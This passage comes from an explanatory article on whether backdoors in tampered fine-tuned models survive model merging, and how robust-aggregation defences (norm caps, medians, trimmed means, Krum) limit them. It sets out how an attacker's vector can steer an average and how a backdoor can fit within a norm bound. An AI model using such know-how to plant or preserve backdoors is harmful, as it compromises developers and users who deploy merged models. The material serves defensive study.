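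Tampering can survive a merge of models trained for different tasks. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged six fine-tunes of CLIP, each for a different image-classification task. Two of the six had been tampered with. Under the most accurate existing merging method they tried, attack success on the two tampered tasks stayed above 70%. In the inequality, $m$ is probably small here because no other member has trained on the tampered task. Attack success also rose on house numbers, although the model fine-tuned for that task was clean. These results do not contradict the experiments of Arora and colleagues, because those experiments required all members to perform the same kind of task.

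### The limit on linear averages

Dilution protects the average only if the attacker's change is limited in size. Research on distributed learning established this before model merging became common. In that setting, many computers each calculate an update to a shared model, and a central server combines the updates, usually by averaging. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single computer sending arbitrary vectors can make any fixed linear combination of the updates equal any vector it chooses, provided every contributor has a non-zero weight.

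The proof takes one line. Write $v_1, \dots, v_M$ for the contributions and $u$ for the attacker's target. For a uniform average, the attacker submits

$$v_M = M\,u - \sum_{i=1}^{M-1} v_i ,$$

and the mean is exactly $u$. Adding honest contributors does not help, because the attacker can compensate with a larger vector.

The theorem assumes an attacker who knows all the other contributions. The publisher of a tampered fine-tune usually doesn't know them, so cannot choose the exact result. The publisher can still offset some of the dilution by making a larger change, but a very large change may ruin the tampered model's own performance, and a developer can see it by comparing the members' weights.

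#### Bounding each member's change

One reply is to cap the size of every contribution. If $\Delta_i$ is member $i$'s change from the pretrained weights, the developer replaces it with

$$\Delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\right),$$

so no member can move a uniform average by more than $C/M$. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) reports that this considerably limited the known backdoor attacks on a handwriting task, and that adding random noise to the weights helped further. It also warns that an attacker could look for the most damaging change within the bound.

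The cap need not make the merged model worse at ordinary tasks. When members' weight changes differ in size, *DisTaC* (2025) recommends shrinking the large ones instead of stretching the small ones, although it studied merging performance without attackers. But $C$ has to be big enough for an honest fine-tune, and a backdoor may fit within the same limit. Arora and colleagues' tampered models normally trained for as long as the clean ones, with the same settings, so their weight changes were probably of similar size. If so, stopping those backdoors would have depended on dilution by the other members rather than on a cap.

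#### Medians and other robust aggregates

The other standard defence replaces the mean with a rule that outliers affect less. Suppose five fine-tuned models change one parameter by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 5. The mean is 1.016 and the median is 0.02. A trimmed mean, here dropping the highest and lowest values, is about 0.023. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses both rules, applied separately to each parameter, and proves limits on the error that bad contributors can cause.

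Other rules treat each contribution as a whole. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the contributions, and *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) uses a version of it that tolerates faults in just under half of the contributors. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which selects the contribution closest to its nearest neighbours. To tolerate $f$ bad contributors out of $n$, Krum requires $2f+2<n$, so tolerating one tampered model requires at least five models in total. Basic Krum returns only one contribution, which would give up the benefits of averaging.

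These guarantees carry over poorly to the merging of large models. A change can stay within the honest range on every parameter and still add up to a large shift across billions of them. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of parameter-wise medians and trimmed means grows with the square root of the number of parameters, if we assume only that the honest contributions have bounded covariance. For 7 billion parameters, that factor is about 84,000. *AGGREGATHOR*, a paper on robust distributed training, notes that most such rules guarantee only that training converges, possibly to a point that the bad contributors have heavily influenced.

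The analysis of Krum also assumes that honest contributions are independent estimates of the same gradient. Fine-tunes trained on different data or for different tasks don't meet this assumption, and an honest one may look like an outlier. Distributed training combines updates over many rounds, while merging usually happens once. The 2018 analysis of medians includes a one-round method, but its guarantee covers strongly convex quadratic problems, and a language model's loss is neither convex nor quadratic.

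*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) reports that tampering can survive merging in practice too, in tests on large language models with several merging methods.

### When the defence is reasonable

How much averaging helps depends on what the developer would otherwise deploy. Arora and colleagues compared the merged model with a single tampered one, which is the right comparison for a developer who has to use a downloaded model and cannot retrain it. For that developer, averaging the model with several unrelated fine-tunes for the same task should reduce the risk. A developer who already has a clean in-house fine-tune only adds risk by merging it with downloads.

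The defence is most reasonable when the developer trains all the members. No outsider then controls any member's weights, which rules out the unbounded change in Blanchard and colleagues' theorem. Poisoned training data is still a threat, and members trained on the same poisoned data can all learn the same backdoor. Training them on data from different sources would make this less likely, but it might also make them harder to average. The pretrained model has to be trustworthy in either case.

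A developer who downloads members needs to know who trained each one, on what data and from which checkpoint. Models from one publisher may share a backdoor, as may models from different publishers that descend from the same tampered upload. The experiments support using at least three or four members, most of them from sources the developer has reason to trust. The developer can check the merged model's ordinary accuracy but usually cannot test whether the backdoor still works, because that requires knowing the trigger.
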